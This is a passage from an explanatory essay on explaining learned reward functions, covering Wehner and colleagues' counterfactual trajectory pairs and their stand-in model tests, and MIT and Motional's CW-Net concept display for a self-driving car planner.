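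Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2024), in *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories*, leave the network as it is and show people examples of its scores. Each explanation pairs a short piece of the robot's behaviour with an alternative that starts in the same situation, and gives the average score per step for each. In their illustration, a car that drives straight scores 4 and one that swerves towards the other lane scores 2. A viewer can guess that the reward penalises swerving or being near the other lane, but would need another pair to find out which.

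Most pairs would teach people very little, so a program searches for good ones. It gives each pair a score from 0 to 1 on six criteria, and then adds up the scores using weights that say how much each criterion matters:

| Criterion | What makes a pair good |
|---|---|
| Validity | The two scores are far apart |
| Proximity | The two behaviours are similar |
| Diversity | The pair differs from those already shown |
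| State importance | It starts where the robot strongly prefers some actions to others |
| Realisticness | The alternative scores well, so the robot might plausibly do it |
| Sparsity | Both pieces of behaviour are short |

Wehner and colleagues tried two ways of generating the alternatives. The simpler one, Deviate and Continue, makes the robot depart from its original course for a few steps and then lets it act as it normally would. The other adapts Monte Carlo tree search, a method that game-playing programs use to choose moves. It builds the alternative one action at a time, testing several continuations before each choice to see which lead to good pairs. Both methods generate alternatives from every point in the robot's original run and keep the best pair.

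The preference for large differences in score could hide the coffee robot's mistake. Suppose its reward were a neural network that gave the same scores as its weighted sum. Moving a path 0.6 farther from the person would raise the score by 0.6, but moving it 0.6 farther from the laptop would raise it by only 0.06. A program that favours large differences would keep choosing pairs about the person. The diversity criterion might not prevent this, because it compares how long the behaviour lasts, when it starts and whether the alternative scored higher or lower, not which object the robot was avoiding. A teacher could watch many accurate pairs without seeing one about the laptop.

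### What a stand-in model learned from the pairs

Wehner and colleagues tested the pairs on a second neural network instead of on people. In their simulated task, an agent moved around a burning building that contained seven people to rescue and a fire extinguisher. A reward network learned from 1,000 demonstrations of the task. The second network was then trained on 800 pairs and tested on how well it predicted the reward network's scores for behaviour that wasn't in those pairs.

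*Counterfactual Explanations of Learned Reward Functions*, Wehner's thesis behind the paper, gives the correlations between the predicted and actual scores, where 1 would be perfect. The test included pairs from all three methods in the table.

| How the program made the pairs | Score of one trajectory | Difference within a pair | Seconds to make a pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 0.60 | 0.59 | 14.86 |
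| Deviate and Continue | 0.51 | 0.53 | 5.46 |
| At random | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.04 |

If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.60 means the stand-in would put two randomly chosen trajectories in the right order about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. So the stand-in learned part of the reward but still made many mistakes.

When the test contained only pairs chosen by the same method as the stand-in's training pairs, the correlation was about 0.95 for all three methods, including random choice. A researcher who ran only that test would have concluded that the stand-in had learned the reward almost perfectly and that it didn't matter how the program chose the pairs. Experiments with people could mislead in the same way if the test situations were too similar to the examples.

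The reward network may have contributed to the errors. Wehner and colleagues describe it as noisy, often giving different scores to situations that look alike. Such a reward may have no short, accurate explanation.

A stand-in is useful for comparing ways of choosing pairs, because training dozens of networks is much easier than recruiting hundreds of people. It also shows that the pairs contain information that carries over to new behaviour, but not that a person would find it. At ten seconds each, 800 pairs would take someone more than two hours to watch. Favouring short pairs hardly helped the stand-in and may have hindered it, but Wehner and colleagues warn that people may need short pairs because they can consider only a few things at once.

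The stand-in also had help that a person wouldn't get, because the researchers described each trajectory to it with 46 features they had written by hand, such as the average distance to the nearest person in danger. The stand-in therefore still needed nameable parts, even though the reward didn't. Someone watching two clips would have to work out which differences mattered, and Peng and colleagues' participants were poor at this until a program isolated the difference. On the other hand, people already know that rescuing someone from a fire is good, so they might learn some rewards from far fewer pairs.

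Predicting a reward is also different from finding its faults. The stand-in had no information about what the researchers wanted the agent to do, so it couldn't have detected that the learned reward was wrong. Wehner and colleagues hope people will use the pairs to spot such errors and then give better demonstrations, and they call for a user study to test whether the pairs inform people.

### A car that has to act through named concepts

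Engineers can also add nameable parts to a neural network. Researchers at MIT and the self-driving car company Motional did this with a driving system in *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, which *Nature* published in September 2026. Their Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net) explains a planner, the part of the car's software that chooses its trajectory. MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* describes how it works:

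1. The planner turns data from the car's cameras and laser sensors into an internal summary of the scene.
2. CW-Net, which learned from 130 million labelled examples of driving scenes, translates the summary into concepts such as "approaching stopped vehicle" and "close to cyclist".
3. The last part of the planner has to use these concepts to choose a trajectory.
4. The car displays the concepts while it drives.

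The third step is meant to make the explanation faithful, meaning it identifies what actually drives the behaviour. A program that watched the car brake and wrote a plausible reason could be wrong without anyone knowing. The researchers also trained CW-Net to copy the original planner's decisions. Tomov (2026) reports in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* that driving performance differed by less than 1% from leading systems. Tomov works at Motional and is one of the paper's authors.

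In one test, the car kept stopping near a traffic cone, and the person supervising it assumed the cone was the reason. The researchers removed the cone, but the car still stopped. CW-Net's display showed that the planner was responding to a stopped vehicle ahead, although there wasn't one. Someone who blamed the cone would have expected the car to stop at every cone but not on an empty road.

A display can also help people see what to change. Centrum.cz's *Autonomní auto podivně zabrzdilo u kuželu* describes how the car repeatedly stopped at one spot near a passenger pick-up zone while the display showed that it was close to another vehicle. When the driver repositioned it relative to the parked cars, the signal weakened and the car drove on.

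In a third case, the car correctly stopped for a cyclist, but the cyclist concept stayed almost inactive. The planner had chosen a trajectory that would have hit the cyclist, and a separate emergency system stopped the car. MIT News attributes this to a planner that wasn't properly configured to detect the cyclist, whereas Tomov writes that the car detected the cyclist but the planner didn't base its decisions on that. In both accounts, the planner didn't cause the stop, but someone judging by behaviour alone would have trusted the planner. The safety driver noticed the display and became more careful around the cyclist.

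MIT News reports that CW-Net helped safety drivers predict the car's behaviour on a private track and significantly improved people's predictions in larger online studies, which used situations recorded in Las Vegas. Neither MIT News nor Tomov gives the number of participants or the size of the improvement. Centrum.cz adds that the explanations helped most when the car's behaviour went against people's first intuition. This fits the tank game result, where reward bars seemed to help with the agent's oddest strategy.

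The researchers tested CW-Net in only a limited set of scenarios and with one type of planner. The Rundown AI's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* reports that the system sometimes misclassifies concepts and that drivers needed time to interpret the probabilities on the display. A safety driver has less time to read a display than someone teaching a robot at a table.

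CW-Net can show that the planner is responding to a cyclist, but it doesn't explain a reward, so it can't show how much delay the car would accept to give the cyclist another metre of space. The coffee robot's teacher needs to see that kind of trade-off, because the robot's reward includes the laptop but gives it too little weight. A display reading "close to laptop" could be faithful without showing that the weight is wrong.

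### Wrong about the road but right about the car

The message about a stopped vehicle was false about the road, but it was useful because it correctly described what the planner was responding to. A participant in Kaufman and colleagues' study would have seen such a message as an explanation error and lost confidence in the car, which would have been the right reaction to the car by the traffic cone. A designer who hid messages that didn't match the road to protect people's ratings would have removed the evidence of the fault.

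An explanation of a learned reward can likewise be faithful even when the reward is wrong. If the coffee robot reports "laptop 0.1, person 1" directly from the weights its planner uses, the teacher can use those numbers to find the mistake. A broader category such as "safety" is shorter but less accurate. "I am uncertain about distance to the laptop" is riskier because the robot infers it from the demonstrations instead of reading it from its reward, and that inference can fail.

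An explanation can be faithful and still not help enough. Wehner and colleagues' pairs gave the network's exact scores, but the stand-in was still left with many errors. Yet an explanation that doesn't track what drives the robot's behaviour can lead a teacher to fix the wrong thing, as the cone misled the person in the car.

Teachers can sometimes check a stated reason the way the researchers checked the cone. If the coffee robot says it took path A to avoid the person, it should switch to B when the person steps away from the table. If it had said it was avoiding the laptop, the teacher could remove the laptop and see that the robot still takes A. This check doesn't work when the robot says it is uncertain about a feature, because moving objects can't show what the teacher was paying attention to during the demonstrations. The robot would have to ask the teacher, who might remember whether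 they were watching the laptop.
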